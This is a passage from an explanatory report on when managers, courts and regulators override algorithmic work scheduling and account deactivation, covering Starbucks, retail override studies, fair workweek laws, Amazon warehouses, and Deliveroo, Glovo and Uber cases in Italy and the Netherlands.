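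IndiGo's accountable manager was also its chief operating officer, but that authority alone did not prevent the failure. Someone with authority over a whole airline may not notice that the crew buffer has fallen to zero unless somebody has the job of reporting it. The head of crew planning is therefore important even without the authority to cut the schedule. If the airline keeps a dated record of each staffing warning and the response to it, an inquiry can determine whether a planner failed to raise the shortage or an executive chose to fly the schedule despite the warning.

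## Shop and warehouse managers who change computed schedules

Shop managers can often change the schedules that software writes for their staff, and employers disagree about how freely managers should do so. A manager may know that a cashier has hurt her back or that a coach party is due at noon, but may also add staff out of habit or save the best shifts for friends. A retail chain has hundreds of managers making such changes every week, which gives researchers far more cases to compare than airlines do and lets them measure whether overrides improve on the software's schedules.

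### Starbucks, 2014 to 2025

In August 2014, Jodi Kantor described the working life of Jannette Navarro, a Starbucks barista in San Diego with a young son, in the New York Times article *Working Anything but 9 to 5*. Starbucks used scheduling software from Kronos. Navarro rarely learned her schedule more than three days before the working week began. One weekend, she was scheduled to work until 11 pm on Friday, then start at 4 am on Saturday and 5 am on Sunday.

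Within days Starbucks promised to stop scheduling anyone to close one night and open the next morning, and to post schedules at least a week ahead. Baristas had to ask their manager for changes, and Starbucks also said it would revise the software to give store managers more input. This suggests that managers had some control over the computed shifts, but not enough.

A year later Noam Scheiber reported in the same newspaper that Starbucks had fallen short of these promises. He had interviewed five current or recent workers, too few to show how common the problems were. More input from managers also had limited value, because a manager who can move shifts around but has no money for extra hours can improve one barista's week only by making another's worse.

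In December 2025 Starbucks agreed to pay about $38.9 million to settle a case brought by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. About $35.5 million of that was for more than 15,000 workers, most of whom would receive $50 for each week worked between July 2021 and July 2024. The city had found more than half a million violations of its Fair Workweek Law, which requires fast-food chains to give workers regular, predictable schedules. The case concerned the schedules workers received and the hours they lost, and the law applies whether software or a manager wrote the schedule.

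Newer software may not solve this problem. In *The $38.9 Million Reason to Rethink How You Schedule*, a post on a job board's website, Palumbo (2026) argues that many employers have bought tools that publish schedules earlier without giving workers more control over them. The post is opinion rather than research, but its distinction between notice and control is useful, because a barista can know about a bad shift three weeks ahead and still be unable to change it.

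### What researchers have measured

The study closest to the question is *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022), which looked at shop managers who could override an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules labour. It became a chapter of Kwon's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), which summarises it as examining how managers can increase a store's labour productivity by overriding the tool. This doesn't mean that the average override helps. The study was still a working paper in 2026, so its results may change.

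A manager can override either the forecast or the schedule computed from it, and changing the forecast affects more of the plan. Suppose the software forecasts 40 customers per half hour on Thursday and schedules two cashiers, one for every 20 customers. The manager expects roadworks to halve the number of customers. If she removes one cashier from the finished schedule, she changes only that shift. If she lowers the forecast to 20, the software will also recalculate breaks and shelf-stacking, and may assign the second cashier to other work. But if she is wrong about the roadworks, those changes will be based on her mistake too.

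The best-known experiment on overrides in retail is about stock. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override an automated tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining products.

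This is probably because the tool had plenty of sales history for an old brake pad, while the merchants knew things about a new product that were not yet in the data. The same may be true of scheduling. On an ordinary Tuesday in an established shop, the software has data from years of similar Tuesdays, and the manager may have little to add. In a new shop, or in a week when half the staff are trainees, the manager probably has better information.

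The 5.77% figure does not apply to managers who change work schedules. The retailer's accounts record the whole cost of sending a brake pad to the wrong branch, but part of the burden of a moved shift falls on the worker, who may have to rearrange childcare. Managers also have an advantage that the car-parts merchants did not, because staff differ from one another in ways that matter to the job.

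George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) concludes from the experiment that the retailer could let its buyers choose which products to stock and let the algorithm use those choices to distribute the stock among shops. In scheduling, managers could similarly supply what they know about events, skills and availability before the solver runs, so that they have less to correct afterwards.

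People may also accept the results more readily. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment at a drinks vending-machine business. Workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to offer, but became more willing once the algorithm took their forecasts into account.

### When overriding is worth it

Whether a company gains from overrides depends on how often they help and on how much they gain or lose. Suppose a chain finds that 40% of its managers' overrides gain $300 each and the other 60% lose $100 each. These figures are invented. If $p$ is the share that help, $G$ the gain from each of those and $L$ the loss from each of the others, the average value of an override is

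$$V = pG - (1-p)L.$$

In this case, $V = 0.4 \times 300 - 0.6 \times 100 = 60$. An override gains $60 on average, even though most overrides make things worse. A head office that looked only at how often managers were right would ban a profitable practice.

The average falls to zero when $p = L/(G+L)$, which here is 25%. If only 20% of overrides help, each one loses $20 on average, and the chain would do better to leave the schedule alone. It would do better still to find out which overrides help, which requires knowing why managers made them.

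Suppose managers made 100 overrides and recorded a reason for each. In 40 cases they gave a specific fact the software lacked, such as roadworks, and 32 of those overrides helped. In the other 60 they wrote something like "felt too thin", and eight of those helped.

| Reason recorded | Overrides | Helped | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact the software lacked | 40 | 32 | $8,800 | $220 |
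| A general feeling | 60 | 8 | −$2,800 | −$47 |
| All | 100 | 40 | $6,000 | $60 |

The chain could earn up to $2,800 more by keeping the first group and asking managers to reconsider the second. It could also add the missing facts to the forecast, so managers would not have to make the same correction every month. Managers make some overrides because the data is wrong, such as when a record still shows a student as free on Wednesday mornings. Correcting the record would make these overrides unnecessary.

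Managers will soon learn which reasons head office likes, and some will write "roadworks" when they mean that the schedule felt understaffed. Occasionally checking the stated reasons against what happened that day would discourage this. The log also needs the name of the person who changed the schedule, the time of the change, the result, and the software's original proposal, so that reviewers can see what the manager rejected.

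The formula leaves out anything the company does not price. In the earlier example of the closing and opening shifts, the manager gives a worker a proper night's rest by paying a more expensive colleague to open the shop, and the override counts as a €4 loss. The company should exclude changes made for rest, safety or legal reasons from the calculation, or managers will have a financial reason to stop making them.

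### Finding out what would have happened

The gain or loss from a single override is the hardest figure to obtain. If a manager adds a cashier and the shop has a good Saturday, it might have had one without the extra cashier.

An online pricing study shows a way round this problem. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two large field experiments, the first covering 32,000 products in 12 countries. They blocked some of the price changes that staff proposed and allowed others, so they could compare staff prices with the algorithm's. Some of the staff's changes improved results and others harmed them, and the researchers could partly predict which changes would help.

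A retail chain could run a trial in which it declines, at random, one in ten of the overrides that are purely a matter of judgement. If 500 shops each propose 100 such overrides, the chain can compare 5,000 declined changes with 45,000 that went ahead. It should exempt any change that affects rest, health or qualifications, and tell managers about the trial, because a manager who doesn't know about it will reasonably conclude that the system is broken.

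The chain also has to count effects outside the manager's own department. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a study of workers in Amazon's American warehouses, pickers, who collect items for orders, described the same problem on a smaller scale. A picker with a widely spread route could log out of the scanner for five minutes, until the system gave the route to someone else. The picker's rate improved, but a colleague had to walk the route. Likewise, a manager who holds on to three spare workers can report an excellent shift while the next department falls behind.

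### Laws that put a price on late changes

Several American cities have laws, usually called fair workweek or predictable-scheduling laws, that make employers pay for changing a schedule after they have published it. New York City requires fast-food employers to give 14 days' notice of a schedule. If they then cut a worker's hours, they owe the worker $20, or $45 with less than seven days' notice and $75 with less than 24 hours' notice. If they add hours, they owe $10 or $15, and the worker can refuse the extra hours.

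Los Angeles bases the payment on wages. Its ordinance, in force since April 2023, covers retailers with at least 300 employees worldwide. It protects people who work at least two hours a week in the city and qualify for California's minimum wage, according to an appendix to Kwon and Raman's study of the law. An employer owes one extra hour's pay for changing the date, time or place of a shift without shortening it, and half pay for any hours it cuts.

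The employer owes those payments whether or not the change turns out well, so a payment of $c$ lowers the average value of an override to $pG - (1-p)L - c$. The table uses the same invented gains and losses as before, with New York's payments for cutting a shift.

| Share of overrides that help | Average value at 14 days' notice or more | Between 1 and 7 days' notice | Less than 24 hours' notice |
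|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $140 | $95 | $65 |
| 40% | $60 | $15 | −$15 |
| 25% | $0 | −$45 | −$75 |
| 20% | −$20 | −$65 | −$95 |

In the second row, the policy earns $60 per override when managers act early but loses $15 when they act on the last day. Managers now have to be right about 44% of the time to break even on the last day, compared with 25% before. Under the law, managers therefore do better financially by reviewing the schedule before publication, when corrections are free.

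Even before the law, a worker who lost a shift the evening before lost wages, and might already have paid a babysitter. The $75 moves some of that loss to the employer, who can take it into account when deciding whether the change is worth making.

The payment can also discourage a manager from correcting a bad schedule, although rules on rest may offset this. In Los Angeles, a worker who consents to start a shift less than ten hours after the previous one must get time and a half for the second shift. At $20 an hour, leaving an eight-hour second shift in place costs the employer an extra $80, while moving it later with no loss of working time costs $20. If a chain's software ignores both payments, it will not propose the cheaper option, so the solver's score should include both.

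These laws generally exempt changes that workers ask for, which gives managers a reason to record their own changes as workers' requests. An override log should therefore show who asked for each change, and workers should be able to see the entry and dispute it.

### Does flexibility pay?

Employers object that they need late changes because demand is unpredictable. Kwon and Raman give them some support in a chapter of Kwon's thesis on fair workweek laws, where they suggest that flexible scheduling may be a key driver of a store's labour productivity. The data came from retailers that had no role in the analysis, though Kwon disclosed consulting income from some of their suppliers.

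Another chapter of the same thesis, however, finds that inconsistent schedules can make workers late or absent more often. This effect is easy to miss in an override log. A manager who moves someone's shift on Thursday sees that Thursday is better staffed, but if the worker arrives late the following Monday, the log is unlikely to show a connection.

The American clothing retailer Gap tested the opposite approach in a nine-month experiment at 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago, starting in November 2015. *Doing Well by Doing Good* reports that a randomly chosen group of the stores adopted practices meant to make schedules more consistent and predictable, and to give workers enough hours and more control. Productivity in those stores rose by 5.1%. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Stable scheduling in retail is good for business and workers* reports that median sales rose by 7%, or about $2.9 million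 during the study.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that stable schedules must cost a retailer money. It is weaker evidence that limiting managers' late changes raised productivity, because the stores adopted several practices together and headquarters paid for extra staff at some of them. The sample was also small, at 28 stores from a single clothing chain. A supermarket selling fresh food may need more late changes than a clothing shop, especially on a hot weekend.

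The best policy may vary between branches of one company. In *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, Gallino and Apaolaza (2026) analysed 280 million shifts at 20 retail chains and found that staff turnover depended on predictability, managers' flexibility, fairness and local conditions. They recommend that managers use scheduling records to find the main problem at each site, such as short rest periods or refused requests for time off. A chain-wide limit on overrides might help a branch where managers keep moving shifts at the last minute, but harm one where they mostly use overrides to approve time off.

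### When employers penalise editing

Some retailers count how often managers edit schedules (Ethan Bernstein, Saravanan Kesavan and Bradley Staats, *How to Manage Scheduling Software Fairly*, Harvard Business Review, 2014). The count helps identify shops where the software works badly, but it becomes a poor guide once managers have to keep it low.

Suppose head office tells managers to make only 50 of the 100 overrides from earlier, which were worth $6,000 in total. Head office would record any cut to 50 as the same success, but the value of the remaining overrides depends on which ones managers give up. If they give up 50 of the harmful ones, the rest are worth $11,000. If they cut at random, the total falls to about $3,000. But the good overrides may be the ones that take time to justify. If managers drop all 40 of those and ten of the others, they are left with 50 harmful overrides that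 cost $5,000.

Amazon has been considering such targets. In July 2026 Business Insider reported on internal documents about software that assigns warehouse workers to positions during the day. One program calculates how many people each area needs, another recommends moving workers between areas, and a third logs what support staff are doing. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of that reporting, Amazon planned to extend the software to dozens of North American sites and expected it to save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Amazon's measures of success for 2026 included fewer manual staffing changes by managers.

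At first the software only made recommendations, and many managers ignored them. Amazon then tested enforcement, which limited how far managers could depart from the software's plan. Shortly after the first test began, one manager asked the engineers to turn it off at once and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended enforcement within minutes. Other managers complained that people who could see packages piling up had to message someone who couldn't, and they asked for warehouse leaders to have their own off switch.

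According to El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, they complained that the software recommended removing staff when package numbers dipped, even though they might recover minutes later, took workers from critical areas, and left people idle while different systems synchronised. One supervisor said that some packages had to go round the warehouse several times. Another asked whether the software knew that a tall, heavily built man would be much better at chasing packages than a 67-year-old woman weighing under 45 kg.

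That last question also shows a danger of relying on managers, who may be discriminating if they assign work by age or size. Both are crude guides to what someone can do. If the job requires lifting a certain weight, the company can record who is able and willing to lift it, and both the software and the manager can use that record.

According to Amazon's documents, the company could not meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is partly true, because if managers change most of the plan, nobody sees how the original would have worked. But if Amazon enforced every decision, nobody would see how the managers' plans would have worked. Blocking a random share of changes, as in the pricing experiments, would let Amazon measure both. It would also let Amazon test its assumption that managers were clinging to old habits, rather than treat every refusal as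 evidence for it.

Amazon told Business Insider that the report's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the technology at a small number of American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the comments came from a handful of managers in a channel set up to collect criticism. It added that the documents described an early stage, not the current system. Leaked complaints can't establish how well the software works overall. The stated aim of reducing manual changes is better evidence because it comes from Amazon's own plans, though those may have changed.

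The documents also acknowledged that some warehouses had "hidden" hours by altering time records. Enforcement cannot be the only cause, because workers described the same practice to Cheon and Erickson, whose fieldwork began in 2020. One worker said that managers edited hours so that a low packages-per-hour figure would not count against them.

When a manager hides hours worked, the next schedule can get worse. If 10,000 packages take 100 hours of work and the manager hides ten of those hours, the records show that 90 were enough. Software that plans from those records will provide 90 hours for the next 10,000 packages. The manager will be ten hours short and will have more reason to hide the overrun. If the manager had instead overridden the schedule and recorded "we needed 100 hours" as the reason, that would have corrected the plan.

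### When managers use the power arbitrarily

Workers do not always welcome a manager's intervention. Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers through their online communities and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 states. They studied software that tracks work rather than software that assigns shifts, but managers could overrule its records in much the same way.

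The system logged "time off task" when a worker had not scanned anything for a few minutes. The worker then had to explain the gap to a manager, who decided whether to clear it. One interviewee said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal. Another said that managers sometimes believed an explanation and sometimes gave a warning for something that was not the worker's fault. A third once had an hour of work recorded as a break, and felt lucky to have a decent relationship with management.

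Cheon and Erickson conclude that managers end up being "the only source of unpredictability" for these workers. That seems too strong, because workers also described scanners that logged them out without warning and conveyor stoppages that hurt their productivity figures. None of the 16 participants was a manager, and all came from communities where workers discuss their problems. Still, the study shows why managers may see their power to override as protection, while the workers who depend on it may feel they can't count on it.

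Taking away managers' power to change computed schedules would leave workers with errors that nobody could correct. It would be better to make managers' decisions more consistent. If a conveyor stops for 20 minutes, the company can excuse that time for everyone on the line, without asking each worker to persuade a manager. For cases that need judgement, it can require managers to give a written reason that the worker can read, and compare how different managers treat similar explanations from workers.

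The same comparison works for shifts. Suppose a manager moves 20 closing shifts in three months, and 14 go to the same two people. There may be a good reason, such as a request from both for evening work. If there isn't, the log shows a pattern that neither could have proved from their own schedule.

Some unfair assignments result from pressure rather than favouritism. One worker who helped run a picking area told Cheon and Erickson that she tried to vary people's days so that nobody picked items all the time. When volume was high, she forgot and sent someone picking for ten hours. A hard constraint on consecutive hours of picking would have prevented that assignment.

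Overloaded managers may also override automated tools more often. In a study of seven sales campaigns described by IESE, a Spanish business school, managers at the fashion chain Zara were more likely to depart from a pricing tool's advice when they had too many recommendations to check. Zara then changed its dashboards so that managers could more easily interpret the revenue resulting from their decisions. Those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more often.

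Managers who agree with the tool more often are not necessarily making better decisions, since they might have been right to disagree. But Zara gave them information about their own results and left the decision with them. A shop manager who learns that her extra Saturday cashier has helped twice in ten weeks can judge for herself when to stop adding one, and keep making the changes that help.

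## Delivery and ride-hailing platforms before courts and regulators in Italy and the Netherlands

People who deliver food or drive passengers for an app often have no manager they can ask to change a bad shift, because software decides who can book a shift, who gets a trip and whose account stays open. In Italy and the Netherlands, unions and drivers challenged these decisions in court, and privacy regulators investigated them. Judges and regulators had to decide when a company must let a person step in, and whether the people it employed to check the software had any real influence.

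### How Deliveroo ranked its riders

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy could book work sessions for the following week. According to the written order of the Tribunale di Bologna (2021), Bologna's court of first instance, the calendar opened every Monday at 11:00 for the 15% of riders with the best statistics, at 15:00 for the next 25% and at 17:00 for everyone else. Later groups could choose only from the sessions that remained.

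The statistics combined reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session but did not log in within its first 15 minutes. Participation depended on how often the rider was available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday. The calculation covered the rider's last 14 days with booked sessions. Riders had to be inside the delivery zone to log in, and the app checked their location.

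A rider who had been in all three groups testified that he could book up to 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third. Deliveroo argued that booking was optional because riders could also log in without a booking when a zone had a free place, but the same rider said he had never found a free place.

### What a missed evening costs

Here is an example with invented riders and scores. Elena, Fabio and Gina have each booked 20 one-hour sessions in their last 14 working days. Each misses the same three on a Saturday evening. Deliveroo never explained its exact formula to the court, so suppose that reliability is the share of booked sessions a rider attends:

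$$r = \frac{\text{sessions attended}}{\text{sessions booked}} = \frac{17}{20} = 85\%.$$

| Rider | Reason for absence | Reliability if every absence counts | Reliability if justified absences don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | Fever | 85% | 17/17 = 100% |
| Fabio | Strike | 85% | 17/17 = 100% |
| Gina | A day at the beach | 85% | 85% |

If the second group requires at least 90% that week, all three riders fall into the third. According to the rider's testimony, someone previously in the first group could lose 38 hours of work the following week for missing three hours. Their participation also falls because the absence was on a Saturday evening.

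The effect can also last. A rider with bookings five days a week replaces the 14-day record in about three weeks, but if Elena can now book only one day a week, the bad Saturday stays in her record for about 14 weeks.

Elena could have cancelled before the session began, and it would not have counted as a missed session. But if she gave less than 24 hours' notice, the day still entered the calculation. The rider who testified said that late weekend cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him to the third group. Deliveroo's witness thought late cancellation might occasionally lower a rider's statistics, but only by affecting participation. If Fabio had cancelled early, the company would have had time to replace him, defeating the purpose of the strike.

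### Why equal treatment was no defence

Three local branches of the Italian union confederation CGIL brought the case in December 2019. On 31 December 2020, Judge Chiara Zompì ruled that the booking system was discriminatory. She did not have to decide whether riders were employees, because Italian discrimination law also covers access to self-employed work. Italy's Supreme Court had already held that this law protects union activity.

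She found indirect discrimination against riders who went on strike. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. She applied the same reasoning to riders who missed work because of illness or disability, or to care for a sick child.

Deliveroo answered that it neither knew nor wanted to know why a rider missed a session, and considered this appropriate for self-employed people. Not asking has some advantages, since the company collects less information about riders' health and managers cannot excuse friends while penalising others. But the judge held that this indifference was the source of the discrimination, because it treated a striker like someone who stayed away for a trivial reason.

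The company also argued that a sick or striking rider could log in and refuse every order. But the rider would first have to travel to the delivery zone to log in, which the judge found incompatible with a strike, and even more so with being ill at home.

Testimony from Deliveroo's own witness showed that the company could correct the statistics. Staff did so when an accident kept a rider from working consecutive shifts and when the site crashed. They used a program that simulated attendance, so the rider kept the earlier score. Internal procedures allowed no other exceptions. The judge concluded that Deliveroo had deliberately chosen not to override the score for other absences.

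The judge objected that riders could not justify an absence with a reason the law recognises, but did not object to advance booking or to rewarding people who cancel in time. Deliveroo could have addressed the problem for illness by accepting evidence of it. Strikes are harder to accommodate because riders may not want to give the company their names. The company could ignore all absences during an announced strike, but Italian courts also allow strikes without notice.

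Deliveroo stopped using the ranked booking times on 2 November 2020, 25 days before the final hearing, and asked the judge to close the case. The unions refused to drop it, and the judge ruled on Deliveroo's past conduct. Because there was no longer a system to stop, she ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and to pay the unions €50,000 in damages. The ruling, made in summary proceedings, did not cover Frank, the algorithm that assigned orders. Deliveroo said Frank did not use the riders' statistics.

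### Foodinho's scores and blocked accounts

Italy's data protection authority also examined how platforms assigned orders. In June 2021 it fined Foodinho, which runs Glovo in Italy, €2.6 million. It ordered the company to check that its algorithms for booking and for assigning orders did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). In a separate case that year, the authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million and told the company to check periodically that its algorithms' results were correct, JD Supra reports.

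The authority investigated Foodinho again after Sebastian Galassi, a rider, died following a road accident during a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Newspapers reported that Foodinho had disconnected his account. The company's explanation appears in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority's second decision. Foodinho said an employee had disabled the account by hand to stop anyone else from using it, and the system had then mistakenly sent its standard deactivation message. It said the closure was marked "other" because the list of reasons for closing an account did not include death.

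The inspectors also looked at the "excellence score" that Glovo gave each rider, based on the last 28 days on which the rider used the app. In Florence, the number of deliveries made up 45% of the score, customer ratings 33%, work at the busiest times 17% and missed bookings 5%. Riders could cancel up to a minute before a session without penalty, so Glovo penalised late cancellations less than Deliveroo did.

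However, Glovo scored riders relative to others in the same city. If $x$ is a rider's result on one measure, and $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest in the city, the description corresponds to

$$n = 5 \times \frac{x-m}{M-m}.$$

In the company's example, the lowest result is 4 and the highest is 5, so a rider with 4.2 gets 1 out of 5, while one with 4.8 gets 4. Small differences between riders can therefore become large ones. The app did not link customer ratings to particular orders, so riders who disagreed with their ratings could complain to a support team only in general terms, and the team had little to check.

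### When a person looked at a block

Foodinho stressed that closing an account permanently required manual action by staff. In 2022 it deactivated 6,369 accounts and blocked 53,861. Only about 36,500 riders made at least one delivery that year, so the number of blocks probably includes repeated blocks or inactive accounts.

A rider suspected of fraud received an email and had six days to reply while the account stayed blocked. Staff considered any reply, then restored or closed the account. A rider who did not reply received a second email announcing the closure. For problems such as an expired document or too much undeposited cash, the system sent the blocking notice automatically, and staff checked the rider's documents before lifting the block.

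In both procedures, the rider could not work until a person had considered their answer. Blocking a rider at once is reasonable if a required document has expired, but if staff take two days to check the new document, the rider loses two days' work after fixing the problem. Any limit on a system's authority to block riders automatically should therefore include a deadline for staff to check the rider's answer.

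Foodinho also had limited control over the software, which belonged to its Spanish parent company. The software's list of possible reasons for blocking riders included "many reassignments" and "bad rating". Foodinho said it did not use either in Italy and had asked its parent to switch them off. Foodinho was responsible for the riders' data but apparently could not remove these options itself.

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It also banned further use of riders' facial recognition data, according to QuotidianoPiù (2024). Foodinho said it had stopped collecting such data in July 2022. The violations listed in Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* include Article 22(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article gives people a right to human intervention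 in certain automated decisions.

The authority also ordered Foodinho to show riders when GPS tracking was on, turn tracking off when the app was in the background, and prevent discriminatory use of customer ratings. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) notes that the decision coincided with the publication of the EU's Platform Work Directive. The authority later extended the deadline for the required changes from 60 to 150 days, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre (2024). With two booking rounds a week, riders could go through about 43 more before that deadline.

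### Uber's two reviewers

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can avoid the prohibition by showing that a human took a meaningful part in the decision. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that EU guidelines require more than a symbolic check by this person, who must be competent and authorised to change the decision.

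Uber deactivated the accounts of several British drivers whom it accused of fraud. It told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only produced a warning. Uber said a specialist team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and two employees had to agree before an account was closed. The court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention" in 2021, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

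The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber again relied on its two reviewers and their protocols. But the appeal judges found the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Turner (2023), a lawyer who assisted the drivers. Nobody had spoken to the drivers in person. WageIndicator's *April 2023* also notes a lack of examples or figures for drivers Uber had heard before permanently deactivating them.

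The first court had accepted Uber's description of the procedure. On appeal, Uber had to prove that its reviewers had the knowledge and power to reach a different decision from the software, and its description did not prove this.

Requiring two reviewers to agree doesn't ensure that they check well. Suppose the software wrongly accuses 100 drivers, and each reviewer can spot 20% of such mistakes. If the reviewers work independently, both miss the mistake in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, so 64 innocent drivers lose their accounts. If they read the same file and notice the same things, 80 drivers lose their accounts. A call to the driver might uncover something missing from the file, such as a broken phone that made a trip look false.

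A company could collect evidence that its reviewers make a difference. The share of accusations they reject is useful, but a low figure might only mean that the software is usually right. For a better test, the company could add, say, 50 accusations it knows to be false. If the reviewers approve 48 of them, they are not checking properly. The company should also record what evidence the reviewers saw beyond the software's warning, and whether they could reject an accusation without asking a superior.

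### What drivers may learn about the algorithm

The Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases, two against Uber and one against the ride-hailing company Ola. Drivers asked for information about how the companies matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated fraud scores. According to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (2023), the companies used such scores to allocate work and set pay. Despite its title, the rulings concerned drivers' data, not their employment status.

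The court granted most of the requests but refused one driver's. The companies had to disclose which factors influenced a decision and how much each one counted, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The judges replied that the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information instead of withholding everything.

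The court limited this right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can strongly influence a decision even when a person makes it, and prefers the Austrian regulator's broader interpretation. Under the Dutch ruling, a company that adds a competent reviewer may no longer have to explain the score the reviewer relies on, even though a driver needs that explanation just as much to challenge the reviewer's decision.

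The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning the case. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' union ADCU.

### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. It found no human involvement when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, according to its *Automated decisions* (2026). PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the conduct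 took place between 2018 and 2022.

Uber called the fine disproportionate, said it would appeal, and said its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute decisions (Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026)). Both sides could be right about the temporary deactivations if people reviewed them only afterwards. But a driver loses income as soon as the account is deactivated, and a later review cannot prevent that.

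Suspected fraud may sometimes justify an immediate block, for example if someone has stolen a driver's account. Low ratings rarely do, because they build up over many trips and the company has time to have someone review them and speak to the driver first.

### How late an outside correction comes

| Case | Start | Outside decision | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveroo's booking system | Unions' claim, December 2019 | Bologna ruling, December 2020 | 1 year |
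| Foodinho's second investigation | Fatal accident, October 2022 | Fine and orders, November 2024 | 2 years and 1 month |
| Uber's automatic deactivations | Complaint in France, 2020 | Dutch fine, August 2026 | About 6 years |

Courts and regulators can correct a system when nobody inside the company does, but usually too late to save the worker's next shift. Once Deliveroo decided to stop using its statistics, it did so between one Monday's booking round and the next. Someone at the company with the power to stop using them could have done so a year earlier, when the unions filed their claim, or used the existing correction program for sick riders in the meantime.

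An outside body can sometimes reverse individual decisions too. In a different 2021 case, an Amsterdam court annulled Uber's automated deactivation of several drivers and ordered the company to reinstate them, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber planned to contest the order. Reinstatement lets a driver work again but does not by itself change the software that closed the account. The Italian authority's ban on facial recognition data, in contrast, applied to every Foodinho rider.

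In a Dutch collective claim, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber breaks Article 22 by deciding without human involvement which driver gets each ride and how much the ride pays, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*. Uber could hardly have a person approve every ride while the passenger waits. If the court agrees with the foundation, it may have to decide whether it is enough that people control the allocation rules and that drivers who lose work under them can get a human review.

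## What the law requires in the European Union, California and New South Wales

Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union, California and the Australian state of New South Wales passed four laws that affect automated scheduling. Unlike the Italian and Dutch rulings, which corrected platforms after the harm, these laws set duties in advance. The table compares whom each law protects, whether the company must name someone, whether that person can overrule the system, and when the company must stop it.

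| | EU Platform Work Directive | EU AI Act | California SB 947 | New South Wales safety law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | People who work through platforms | People affected by "high-risk" AI, including some schedulers | Employees | All workers |
| Whom the company must appoint or name | Overseers, and a contact person for workers | Overseers | A reviewer, and a contact person for the worker | Nobody |
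| Power to overrule | Overseers can override decisions | Overseers can override or stop the system | The reviewer can bar the use of a result | Not specified |
| When the company must stop the system | If appropriate, after a rights breach or a high risk of discrimination | If its use may endanger health, safety or rights | No general duty | No express duty, but the company must control the risk |
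| Start | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2027 | On proclamation |

None of them requires an accountable owner for the scheduling system, although aviation rules require a similar post for a whole airline.

### People who work through platforms

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It does not cover a supermarket that schedules its own cashiers, but it probably covers an app that sends self-employed nurses to hospitals on request, even if they work on the same wards as nurses whom the hospital schedules itself.

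Most of the directive's rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. They also apply when software only supports a person's decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had given drivers a right to an explanation only for fully automated decisions, but under the directive a platform can't avoid explaining a decision by adding a human reviewer.

Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions. These overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override the system. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work. This rule addresses the kind of fear found among London ambulance staff in 1992, when many believed they could lose their jobs for challenging a deadline. But it protects only people the platform has assigned to oversight. A dispatcher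 who raises the same problem without that role has to rely on other laws.

Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. Mistaken deactivations appear to be common. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

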